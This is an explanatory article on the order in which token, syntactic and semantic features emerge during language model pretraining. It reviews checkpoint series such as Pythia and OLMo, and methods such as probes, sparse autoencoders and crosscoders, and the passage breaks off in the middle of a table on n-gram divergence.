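# The order in which token, syntactic and semantic features emerge during language model pretraining

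## Checkpoints, features and the proposed order

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of words and learns to predict each one from those before it. Researchers save copies of the model during pretraining and compare them to find out when it starts to represent particular words, grammatical structure and meaning. According to a common summary of this work, features for single words and short word sequences appear first, then features for syntax, and finally features for abstract meaning. The evidence comes from a few families of openly released models and a few methods for looking inside them.

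### How training proceeds

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, usually with the preceding space attached. The widely studied Pythia models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is a number that gets smaller as the probability given to the actual next token rises. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 on the usual logarithmic scale. Whatever a model learns in pretraining, including grammar, it learns because doing so lowers the loss, without being given labels such as "noun".

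At each step of training, the program feeds the model a batch of text, calculates which way to change each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to lower the loss, and changes them all slightly. The learning rate sets how large the changes are. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. It is a complete model, though not fully trained, so anyone who downloads it can run it on any sentence and examine what happens inside. The weights start out random. A number called the seed determines their starting values and the run's other random choices, so any differences between two runs that are identical except for the seed are due to chance.

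The model processes text through a stack of layers. A Pythia model with 70 million weights has 6 layers, and one with 12 billion has 36. At each layer, the model holds a hidden state for every token position, which is a vector of 512 numbers in the smaller model and 5,120 in the larger. Each layer takes the hidden states from the layer below and mixes in information from earlier positions. By the middle of the network, the hidden state at the last word of "The keys to the cabinet" can therefore carry information about both "keys" and "cabinet". After the last layer, a matrix called the readout, with one row of weights per vocabulary token, turns the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The readout's weights change during training, as do the rest of the model's weights.

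### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction in the hidden states that is active for a recognisable kind of input. For example, hidden states far along one direction might all belong to tokens inside quotation marks, and those far along another to French text. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the superposition hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has individual units by letting their directions overlap. If so, a single number in a hidden state will seldom mean much by itself, and finding the features requires specialised methods.

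The older tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the hidden states. To test for subject number, the researcher runs a few hundred sentences through a checkpoint, labels each hidden state "singular" or "plural", fits the classifier to some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the hidden states hold the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also score well for uninteresting reasons, such as having memorised which nouns in the test are plural. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, guard against this by using different nouns in the training and test sentences. They also fit the same kind of classifier to the bare words of the prompt, and they probe the untrained network at step 0, because some distinctions may be readable before any learning.

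Unlike a probe, which finds only what researchers choose to look for, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each hidden state from a few of them. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) use a dictionary of 32,768 entries and reconstruct each hidden state of 2,048 numbers from only 32 of them. Each entry is a candidate feature. To label it, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly (up to 50 per feature in this study) and judges what it detects. Choosing the size of the dictionary also takes judgement. Inaba and colleagues point out that too many entries can split one concept into several features, and too few can merge several concepts into one. When researchers fit a new dictionary to every checkpoint, the numbering of features starts afresh, so entry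 9 at step 1,000 has no particular connection with entry 9 at step 10,000. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder for several checkpoints at once, avoids that problem.

### The three classes

He and colleagues test subject-verb agreement with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are", which can also illustrate what a feature of each class would detect.

A token-level feature is active for one particular token. One such feature would be active only at "keys" in this sentence, and it would be just as active for the keys of a piano. Real examples are often odder. The features that Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) label by hand in *Crosscoding Through Time* include detectors for the word pieces "-ans", as in "vans", and "-ists", as in "elitists". The first stage of the proposed order also includes n-gram statistics, which are how often single tokens (unigrams), pairs (bigrams) and longer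 runs occur in the training text. A model that had learned only bigrams would do well at predicting "the" after "to", but it would have to predict the verb from "cabinet" alone and would probably choose "is".

To choose "are", the model needs something like a syntactic feature, which tracks grammatical category or structure. A simple one would be active at "keys" because it is a plural noun, and equally active at "students". A more complex one would be active at "cabinet", a singular noun, because the subject of the clause is plural. Others might mark "to the cabinet" as a phrase modifying the noun before it, or mark where the subject ends. All of these features should stay equally active if the words change but the structure doesn't.

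A semantic feature tracks meaning, which can refer to at least four things. The first is word meaning. Such a feature is active for "keys" and for the Japanese word for keys, but not for the keys of a piano. The second is who does what to whom with what. In "The keys open the cabinet", the keys are the instrument. The third is a broader concept such as security, which might be active throughout a passage about locks, guards and passwords. The fourth is knowledge of the world, which makes "missing" a likelier continuation of the example than "asleep". These four may emerge at different times, so the claim that semantic features emerge last is unclear unless we know which kind it refers to. Inaba and colleagues study the first kind and, in part, the third. They call a feature concept-level if it is active for expressions with the same meaning ("cat" and its Japanese equivalent) or with related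 meanings ("cat" and "dog").

Some features do not fit neatly into one class. Bayazit and colleagues describe one that detects plural nouns for human beings, such as "people", "students" and "bloggers". It could be classed as syntactic, because plurality is grammatical, or as semantic, because being human is part of what the nouns mean. Inaba and colleagues classify features as token-level or concept-level, with no class for syntax, so a plural-noun detector has no obvious place in their scheme.

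Researchers dispute the order in which features emerge. They disagree about what the token, syntactic and semantic classes mean, what counts as a feature emerging, and how consistently the order repeats across training runs, model sizes and training texts.

### The public checkpoint series

Answering these questions requires models whose developers saved and released their training checkpoints. Commercial developers rarely do, so the research relies heavily on a few public series.

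Pythia is the best documented of these for the early part of training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, for the research group EleutherAI. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, all models read the same text in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model at the same step cannot come from the data. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens.

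Each model has 154 checkpoints. The first is the untrained network at step 0. The next ten double in step number from 1 to 512, and the rest come every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 until training ends at step 143,000. A preliminary release lacked the checkpoints before step 1,000, which the team added when it retrained the suite.

| Step | Tokens processed | Share of training | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
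| 1 | 2.1 million | 0.0007% | |
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% | |
| 128 | 268 million | 0.09% | |
| 256 | 537 million | 0.18% | |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% | last of the doubling checkpoints |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% | first of the regular checkpoints |
| 1,430 | 3.00 billion | 1.0% | end of learning-rate warmup; no checkpoint here |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.4% | |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 3.5% | |
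| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 7.0% | |
| 50,000 | 105 billion | 35% | |
| 100,000 | 210 billion | 70% | |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% | end of training |

Some authors name the checkpoints by the number of training tokens, rounding each step to 2 million tokens. Bayazit and colleagues' "1B" and "4B" checkpoints are steps 512 and 2,000, and their "286B" checkpoint is the final one, at step 143,000.

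The row for step 1,430 marks the end of warmup, during which the learning rate rises from zero to its maximum. The rate then declines slowly to a tenth of that maximum. Each update therefore changes the weights less at step 100 than at step 1,400, so the step at which a feature emerges during warmup depends partly on the schedule the developers chose.

The deduplicated Pile holds about 207 billion tokens, so the Pythia models trained on it begin a second pass a little more than two-thirds of the way through training. The released Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000 is faulty. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) traces its weights to a different run, so a sudden jump in a Pythia-1B curve at that step is an artefact.

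OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers much longer training. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, each trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, along with the data and hundreds of checkpoints. Each training step for these models processes about 4 million tokens, twice as many as in Pythia. Later versions lack different early checkpoints. For OLMo-2-7B, He and colleagues could follow training from step 150, but they found no checkpoint of Olmo 3 between steps 0 and 1,000. The 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 has a separate early series, which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes as 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000.

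The other two series matter because their models were trained on more than English. BLOOM is a multilingual family of models with 560 million to 176 billion weights. It has few checkpoints, and in a survey of public suites, Biderman and colleagues counted eight for the BLOOM model with the fewest. To follow features across languages, Bayazit and colleagues used checkpoints from a BLOOM model with about 1 billion weights, taken at 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens.

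Inaba and colleagues study llm-jp-3-1.8B, a model from the Japanese project LLM-jp (*LLM-jp*, 2024). Its training corpus contains 950 billion tokens of English and 592 billion of Japanese. Training runs for 988,240 steps and about 2.1 trillion tokens. Each step covers about as many tokens as in Pythia, but the run is seven times as long. Step 1,000 is therefore 0.7% of the way through Pythia's training and 0.1% of the way through this model's, so two studies can find that a feature emerges after the same number of tokens but at different percentages of training.

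Most of these series contain one run of each model. Biderman and colleagues considered repeating their series with 25 seeds, which they estimated would cost about $10 million. Repeated runs exist for small models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses ten seeds of a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and several seeds each of two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained.

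### How finely a feature can be dated

Researchers can date a feature only to the interval between two checkpoints. If a feature is absent from Pythia at step 256 and present at step 512, it may have formed at any step in between, a span of 537 million tokens. The next interval, from step 512 to step 1,000, covers another billion. If a syntactic feature and a semantic feature both first appear in that interval, no analysis of the saved checkpoints can show which came first. Any exact step suggested by a smooth curve through the measured points is a guess, because nothing was measured between checkpoints.

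In practice the gaps between checkpoints are wider, because each extra checkpoint takes more computing time. Ge and colleagues use 32 of the 154 Pythia checkpoints. They keep all 20 before step 10,000 but only eight from step 47,000 to the end, about 14,000 steps (29 billion tokens) apart. Inaba and colleagues use six checkpoints of the LLM-jp model, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. A feature they first see at step 10,000 could have formed at step 1,100.

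Some public models cannot be used to study the early part of the order because their checkpoints are too far apart. Apertus-8B has a checkpoint roughly every 210 billion tokens, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). At the first checkpoint, it had processed as much text as Pythia had at step 100,000.

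## What it means for a feature to have emerged

Suppose a researcher wants to know when a Pythia model acquired a feature for plural subjects, which helps it continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Even with a checkpoint for every training step, several answers would be defensible. Researchers test for a feature in four ways, and a model can pass the tests at different points in training. When a test score rises gradually, they also have several ways to choose the step at which the feature emerged.

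### Four tests for the same feature

One test is to look for the feature in a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's hidden states. If the autoencoder for step 1,000 has an entry that is active at plural subjects and little else, the feature counts as present at that step. Autoencoder training favours entries that help reconstruct the hidden states, so such an entry means that plural subjects change those states regularly and by a fairly large amount. A distinction that changes the hidden states only slightly may get no entry, even if the model's next-word prediction depends on it.

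A probe can pick up a small difference because its labels specify what to look for. A feature such as subject number is available once a probe can tell singular from plural subjects in new sentences. But the model need not have learned an available feature, because a probe can read much of the input even when the weights are random. For example, He and colleagues use the prompt "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to" and probe for whether the recipient is the first or the second name. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe is already right 93% of the time at step 0, so only a rise above that value can count as learning.

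Neither test shows that the model uses the feature. To find out, researchers set the feature's activation to zero, let the remaining layers run, and compare the new output with the original. Bayazit and colleagues take the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one, and define the feature's effect as the increase in this difference after removal. Suppose a model gives the right verb, "are", a probability of 0.30 and the wrong verb, "is", 0.40, and removing the feature changes these to 0.10 and 0.50. The difference rises from 0.29 to 1.61, so the feature has an effect of 1.32. The model therefore uses the feature, even though the wrong verb is more probable both before and after removal.

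This model would fail the remaining test, native expression, which requires its own output to score "are" above "is". Grammar benchmarks measure native expression. If the prompt were only "The keys", a model could pass using bigram statistics alone, so test designers add phrases such as "to the cabinet" to rule this out.

### Onset, peak, plateau and threshold

Each test gives a curve with one number per checkpoint, such as an accuracy or a decoder norm. The curve's onset is where it starts to rise, its peak is its maximum, and its plateau begins where it stops improving. Many researchers instead date a feature to the first checkpoint where the curve reaches a set threshold. The choice of criterion can reverse the order in which two features appear to emerge. This table shows invented strengths for a syntactic feature, plural subject, and a semantic feature that is active in passages about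 security.

| Step | Plural subject | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 512 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 50,000 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A researcher could correctly report from these curves either that syntax precedes meaning or the opposite, depending on how they define emergence. Measured by onset, the syntactic feature comes first, at step 512 versus step 1,000. Measured by peak, the semantic feature comes first, at step 5,000 versus step 143,000. The semantic feature is also first to plateau, at step 5,000 versus step 50,000, if the plateau starts at the checkpoint from which a curve stays within 0.1 of its final value. If emergence means crossing a threshold, the order depends on the threshold chosen. The syntactic feature is first at 0.2, the semantic feature is first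 at 0.5, and at 0.9 the semantic feature never emerges.

All of these criteria have known weaknesses. An onset is hard to tell from noise, so researchers add conditions. To date when word categories become readable from the readout, He and colleagues require accuracy to be at least 55% and at least five percentage points above its value at step 0 for three checkpoints in a row. A peak can depend on a trivial late gain. For example, the plural-subject feature in the table is nearly complete at step 50,000 but peaks at the end of training. A threshold can be absolute or relative to each curve's range, and this choice affects how closely different models seem to agree.

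Ge and colleagues find that most of the features that form during Pythia's training start forming around step 1,000 but peak at widely scattered later steps. Some form abruptly and others gradually. Because their onsets differ so little, any order among these features has to come mainly from their peaks.

### Following one feature with a crosscoder

The curves of Ge and colleagues are decoder norms, and what they mean depends on how a crosscoder works. Write $a_t(x)$ for the hidden state that checkpoint $t$ holds for token $x$ of some text. The crosscoder takes in the hidden states of all checkpoints for that token and produces one code, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero:

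$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t\,a_t(x)+b\Big)$$

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix $E_t$. The crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs and an offset $b$, and the function $\sigma$ then sets weak values to zero. Entry $i$ of the code, $f_i(x)$, is the activation of feature $i$, and it is the same for every checkpoint. The crosscoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's hidden state from this shared code, using a separate decoder matrix $D_t$ and offset $c_t$ for each:

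$$\hat a_t(x)=D_t\,f(x)+c_t$$

Column $i$ of $D_t$, written $D_{t,i}$, is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and its length $\lVert D_{t,i}\rVert$ is the decoder norm. Fitting the crosscoder means minimising

$$\sum_t \lVert a_t(x)-\hat a_t(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert D_{t,i}\rVert\big)$$

over many tokens. The left-hand sum is the reconstruction error. The right-hand sum is a penalty that grows with the size of each feature's contribution at each checkpoint, which keeps the number of active features small, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the decoder norm to close a loophole. If it counted only the activations, the fit could halve all of them, double all the decoder norms, and lower the penalty without changing any reconstruction.

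The decoder norm falls towards zero at checkpoints where a feature is absent, because a larger norm would increase both the squared error and the penalty. Suppose the plural-subject feature has an activation of 2 at "keys". At step 143,000, the hidden state contains a component of length 1 in the feature's direction, and a decoder norm of 0.5 reconstructs it exactly, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. At step 64, the hidden state has no such component, but the activation is still 2 because all checkpoints share one set of activations. A decoder norm of 0.5 would therefore add a vector of length 1 that doesn't belong there, which would raise the squared error by about 1 and add to the penalty.

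In practice, the norms stay slightly above zero where a feature is inactive, because the function $\sigma$ that Ge and colleagues use compares the feature's contribution at each checkpoint with a learned threshold. The heights of two features' curves are not comparable. As He and colleagues point out for a crosscoder of the same design, doubling all of a feature's activations and halving its decoder norms does not change the fit, so only the shape of a curve is meaningful. Both groups therefore divide each curve by its maximum when they plot it.

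Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of two models, layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, at the 32 checkpoints described earlier. They used 800 million tokens of text from SlimPajama, a broad collection of documents. They tried dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features for the smaller model, but only 32,768 for the larger one. The largest Pythia-160M dictionary has 128 features per dimension of the hidden state, while the Pythia-6.9B dictionary has 8, so differences between the two models' results may come from dictionary size. The overall pattern of curves in Pythia-160M stayed nearly the same when they used only 16 checkpoints or replaced SlimPajama with educational web pages.

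They also checked the decoder norm against probes. For each feature in their smallest dictionary, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict from the hidden state whether the feature was active. If the norm measures how strongly a feature is present, the probe should make larger errors where the norm is low. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged -0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153, so the two agreed closely for most features and less well for a minority. Because the probes' labels came from the crosscoder's own feature activations, the check supports using the norm to measure how readable a feature is, but it doesn't show that the feature detects what its human-written label describes.

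Some features in these dictionaries are present at step 0, before any training, so a feature's presence in a dictionary needs to be compared against the same baseline as a probe's result. The norms of these features drop and recover around step 128, then slowly decline.

The crosscoder also shows that most features change direction sharply around step 1,000, so that their directions before and after are almost at right angles. They keep rotating afterwards, but much more slowly. A feature stays active on the same tokens throughout the sharp turn. A researcher who fitted a probe at step 512 and applied it unchanged at step 2,000 might therefore conclude, wrongly, that the feature had vanished.

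### Split, dead and unreadable features

The alternative to a crosscoder is a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint. Ge and colleagues found that their crosscoder reconstructed each checkpoint's hidden states about as well as an autoencoder fitted to that checkpoint alone, with about as many active features. With separate autoencoders, researchers also have to match features from one checkpoint to the next. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) describes one procedure. It compares how strongly features from neighbouring checkpoints are active on the same texts, pairs them so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and accepts a pair only if its similarity is at least 0.5. An unbroken chain of pairs counts as one feature. If a feature's similarity to its match at the next checkpoint were 0.49, the feature would appear to die and a new one to be born. Even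 two dictionaries trained on the same hidden states learn partly different features if their random seeds differ, according to He and colleagues.

Crosscoders can also split one feature's history across several dictionary entries. In the 98,304-feature dictionary, Ge and colleagues found three entries that were all active on long passages with repeated text. Each appeared suddenly, lasted for one stretch of training and disappeared suddenly, and the stretches did not overlap. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one entry of this kind was active, but the total number of these entries grew with the size of the dictionary. The most likely explanation is that the model had one feature whose activity pattern changed slightly over time, and that a large dictionary had room for each version. Each entry taken separately would give the feature a different date of emergence. Ge and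 colleagues consider such splits rare and find them mainly among features that are active very often.

A feature can also be present in a model when its decoder norm for that model is near zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two ways this can happen for the base model in crosscoders fitted to a base model and its chat version. The penalty may remove the feature's contribution because it is smaller in the base model, or other entries may already rebuild that contribution. Both problems affect crosscoders with an L1 penalty, which increases in proportion to a feature's contribution. For this reason *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a later method for comparing two models, omits it. In a series of checkpoints, the first problem would make a slowly growing feature seem to emerge later than it did. The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues use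 an L1 penalty. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for large contributions, which reduces the pressure to shrink them.

Bayazit and colleagues measured how well the decoder norm predicts how much a model uses a feature. For each of four agreement tests, they took the ten features with the largest estimated effects, removed them one at a time at two checkpoints, and compared the ratio of the two effects with the ratio of the decoder norms. The rank correlation averaged 0.79 for Pythia-1B and 0.84 for OLMo-1B. The relative indirect effect, a measure based on each feature's estimated effect on the answer, reached about 0.95 in both. Between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, when Pythia-1B is starting to learn agreement, the norm's correlation averaged 0.71, and on one of the four tests it was only 0.32. These figures are rough because each test used only ten features, but they suggest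 that the norm is a weaker guide to feature use in the period that matters for the order of emergence.

Dead features, entries that are never active, are a smaller problem. A crosscoder for three Pythia-1B checkpoints had about 19 dead features out of 16,384, although one for two OLMo-1B checkpoints, taken after 33 billion and about 3 trillion training tokens, had 425. A more serious problem is that features from very early checkpoints are often hard for people to interpret, as Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge. The early features that are labelled may be mostly simple ones, such as detectors for a single word piece. If so, hand-labelled samples would exaggerate the share of token-level features early in training.

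### Available but not yet expressed

Behavioural tests avoid dictionaries altogether, but they bring in another part of the model that is still learning. The score of a token is the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ and the token's row $w$ in the readout. Between two checkpoints both change, so the change in the score has three parts, as He and colleagues set out:

$$\Delta(h\cdot w)=\Delta h\cdot w+h\cdot\Delta w+\Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

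Suppose the hidden state and the readout row each contain one number, $h$ and $w$, and the score is their product. If $h$ rises from 1 to 2 and $w$ from 0.5 to 2, the score rises from 0.5 to 4. The output shows only the total increase of 3.5, of which the change in the hidden state alone accounts for 0.5, the change in the readout alone for 1.5, and the interaction between them for the remaining 1.5.

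To separate the hidden state from the readout, He and colleagues use a readout swap, in which they score a hidden state from one checkpoint with the readout from another. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's own readout scores "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but the final readout, applied to the same hidden state, scores "are" higher. A probe provides a comparison that doesn't use a readout.

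The model scores "are" above "is" when $h\cdot(w_{are}-w_{is})$ is positive, so its output works like a linear probe whose direction is fixed by the readout's rows. A fitted probe can use any direction that separates singular from plural. If the output is right about every sentence, some linear probe can be too. But a probe can also succeed where the output fails, because the hidden states may separate the two cases along a direction that $w_{are}-w_{is}$ does not yet match.

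He and colleagues ran this comparison on Pythia-6.9B with 320 prompts, combining 20 nouns, singular and plural, with eight phrases that end in a singular noun, such as "to the cabinet". By step 512, a probe for the subject's number is close to its maximum, and a simple version with a single direction is right 93% of the time, up from 60% at step 0, while the model's own output is right 50% of the time, which is chance. On a second set of 2,000 prompts, with more nouns and twelve pairs of verbs, the probe is right 95% of the time and the output 49%. Probes given only the words of the prompt stay near chance on the 320 prompts, so the wording alone doesn't reveal the answer.

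The output has begun to improve by step 1,000, the next checkpoint the researchers examined, and by step 2,000 it is right 100% of the time on the first set and 90% on the second. The delay therefore falls between two consecutive checkpoints and could be a few steps or several hundred.

The gap between probe and output varies by construction. In Pythia-1B, He and colleagues tested prompts like "The author that admires the senators", where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. The probe reaches 100% by step 512, while the output is still at 55% at step 2,000 and ends training at 79%. Agreement across a relative clause therefore emerges in this model as early as agreement across a short phrase if emergence means availability, but much later and only partially if it means expression. In Pythia-6.9B, probe and output improve together for the choice between "herself" and "himself",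 with no early gap.

He and colleagues also scored the step-512 hidden states on agreement using the readouts of the other intermediate checkpoints, and the best of these did no better than chance. If a slow readout were the only obstacle, one of the later readouts should have helped, so the hidden states themselves probably had to change before any readout of this kind could use them. At step 1,000 in Pythia-1B, the final readout does raise agreement accuracy, from 80% to 92.5%. But accuracy falls to 57% after a rotation that brings the final readout as close as possible to the current one, so the gain depends on how the two readouts are oriented.

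The evidence for a slow readout is stronger for ordinary next-token prediction, but the lag is mostly in languages that the model rarely saw. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying the step-1,000 readout to Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states lowers the loss by 1.50, a large improvement on the logarithmic scale used earlier. Applying it to the step-512 states lowers the loss by 0.15. Only 2.3% of the test tokens are in English, the main language of Pythia's training data. For English, even the best readout lowers the loss by just 0.05 at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout makes the step-256 predictions worse.

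To test whether features are used, He and colleagues trained a crosscoder to reconstruct each token's row of weights in the readout, then looked for the features that separate the right verb from the wrong one. With step-1,000 hidden states and the reconstructed final readout, removing eight of these features lowered agreement accuracy from 90% to 49%, while keeping only those eight gave 94%. Removing eight comparable features instead gave 93%. At this one combination of checkpoints, the eight features account for almost all of the distinction between the right and wrong verb.

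*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a similar delay on a very different task, in which a model must report the location of a signal injected into its hidden states. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe finds the location 98.3% of the time in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the model's own answers are at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the model answers correctly 89.6% of the time. The probe already scores 37.2% at step 0, so part of its accuracy does not come from pretraining.

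A probe's advantage can also be smaller than it seems. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) studies models that have to track the value of a variable through a short program. When a model gets the value wrong, a probe can often recover the right one, but this is often the token the model ranks second. The probe did not beat the model's own scores in any of the six models. The agreement test is less open to this objection because it compares only two verbs. It still has a threshold, though. A checkpoint that always scored "is" above "are" would get 50%, even if the margin were smaller after plural subjects.

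### When the readout itself changes

He and colleagues used the same crosscoder on readout weights to date changes in the readout. They measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far decoder norms rose or fell and how far directions rotated, and combined them into a score that is high only when several kinds coincide. To see how easily such overlap could occur by chance, they shifted each of the six series in time independently and recomputed the score, 200 times per model.

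In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the score is highest between about steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The evidence is clear for the two smaller models (p = 0.005) and weaker for the largest (p = 0.04). Categories of word meaning also become readable from the rows around this time. OLMo-2-7B scores highest between steps 9,000 and 28,000, 1% to 3% of the way through its main pretraining phase, but chance alignments matched that score too often to rule out coincidence (p = 0.12). The Pythia window may therefore be specific to that training recipe, whose warmup ends within the window, at step 1,430.

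Of the 21 dictionaries fitted to the Pythia readouts, 20 give the same window, but the histories of single features depend much more on the dictionary. The median step at which features peak ranges from 0 to 8,000, depending on the dictionary's size and penalty. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features are strong early and then decay. Refitting it without the checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02%, although the model was the same. The steps at which features peak are therefore hard to compare between studies unless their dictionaries and checkpoints match.

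To test whether the readout's speed matters, He and colleagues trained small models of 31 million weights from the same starting point and on the same text. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, normal, or four times normal. The median peak of the readout's features moved from step 128 to 64 to 32 as the rate rose. In a fourth run, halving the warmup length left the median at step 64.

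A faster readout also narrowed the early gap between availability and expression. In this test, the probe and the output had to identify which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to. The gap closed by step 1,024 in every run except the one with the slow readout, where it closed by step 2,048. At step 128, the run with the fast readout had a loss 1.20 below that of the normal run, but the final losses of all the runs were within 0.06 of one another. A developer's choice of learning rate can therefore change when an ability appears in the output, with little effect on how good the final model is. The experiment shows this for token frequency, and nobody has yet repeated it for agreement.

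He and colleagues list several limitations. They trained each small model once and stopped at 10 billion tokens. The readout holds about 42% of all weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its speed may matter less in larger models. Their probes are linear and look only at the final hidden state of the last word, so they could miss information held elsewhere or in a less accessible form. Choosing between two verbs is also easier than producing the right one. On the relative-clause prompts, the finished Pythia-6.9B scores the right verb above the wrong one 75% of the time, but never ranks it first in the whole vocabulary.

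### What takes up space and what affects predictions

A more general reason the dictionary test and the removal test can disagree is that most of what is needed to rebuild a hidden state may have little effect on the output. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured this at eight checkpoints and six layers in each of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B.

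The researchers first broke the hidden states down into a fixed number of candidate directions, using four standard mathematical methods. They gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to meet one of two goals, with a penalty on their total. When the goal was to rebuild the hidden states, the weights added up to 73.0% of the number of directions. When it was to preserve the model's predictions, they added up to 6.6%. In both cases, the researchers ran the rest of the model on the rebuilt hidden states. With the 6.6% version, next-token accuracy fell by only 0.80 percentage points.

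The hidden states in that version were barely recognisable. On a scale where 1 is the error from replacing every hidden state with the average one, the error was 0.959, compared with 0.215 when the goal was reconstruction. Bernas and colleagues explain the difference with an approximation that holds for small errors:

$$\text{change in predictions}\approx\tfrac12\times\text{sensitivity}\times\text{squared error}$$

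Sensitivity is how strongly the rest of the network responds to errors in the relevant directions. In a hypothetical example, a squared error of 10 where the sensitivity is 0.01 changes the predictions by 0.05, while a squared error of 1 where the sensitivity is 1 changes them by 0.5, so the smaller error has ten times the effect. The formula is meant for small errors, and those in the experiment were large, so it suggests a mechanism but doesn't prove that the mechanism operated there.

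The two percentages are also less precise than they look. Bernas and colleagues used the same penalty for both goals, although the goals are on different scales, and a different penalty would have given different figures. A third goal, preserving what a simple learned translation into the model's output layer could recover, is closest to availability and took 83.4% of the budget. None of the four methods was a sparse autoencoder, but sparse autoencoders and crosscoders are also trained to rebuild hidden states, so their features may reflect what takes up space in those states more than what the model uses.

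Bernas and colleagues refit the directions at every checkpoint without trying to follow any of them from one checkpoint to the next, and they do not date when any feature emerges. Dating when a model starts to use its plural-subject feature requires both following the same feature across checkpoints and removing it at each one. Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues study agreement this way.

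## Token-identity and n-gram features

In the proposed order, features for single tokens and short word sequences come first. The evidence concerns three things that appear at very different times in the Pythia models: features that are active for one token, predictions that match n-gram statistics, and features that carry the identity of the previous token. Many single-token features exist before training begins, predictions match word frequencies most closely around step 128 or 256, and previous-token features appear from about step 1,000.

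### Token features, n-gram predictions and previous-token features

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a token-level feature for "century". Such a feature identifies the token at the current position and implies nothing about what the model predicts next.

Matching n-gram statistics is a property of a model's output. A model matches unigram statistics if it gives every token a probability equal to its overall frequency, whatever the preceding text. This requires only one fixed set of scores. To match bigram statistics, the model must use the current token, for example to predict a noun or an adjective after "the". The hidden state at "the" contains the token's identity from the start because the model builds that state from the token's own vector, so no information needs to move between positions.

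A previous-token feature is active at any token that follows a particular token, so computing it requires moving information from one position to the next. In "The keys to the cabinet", a feature for tokens that follow "the" would be active at "keys" and "cabinet". It would not help with bigram predictions, but a model needs something like it to match trigram predictions, which depend on the last two tokens.

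### Comparing predictions with n-gram statistics

The usual measure of the match is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $q(w)$ is the frequency of token $w$ in the n-gram statistics and $p(w)$ is the probability the model gives it, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_w q(w)\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the model gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $q$. The distribution $q$ is the same at every position for the unigram divergence, but depends on the current token for the bigram divergence.

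Suppose a language has only three tokens, and its text alternates between "the" and a noun, which is "keys" 80% of the time and "cabinet" 20%. Overall, "the" makes up 50% of the text, "keys" 40% and "cabinet" 10%. The table shows three models of this language, with figures averaged over positions. The third model follows the bigram statistics, except that it gives about 2% of its probability to tokens that never occur in that position.

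| Model's predictions | Unigram divergence | Bigram divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
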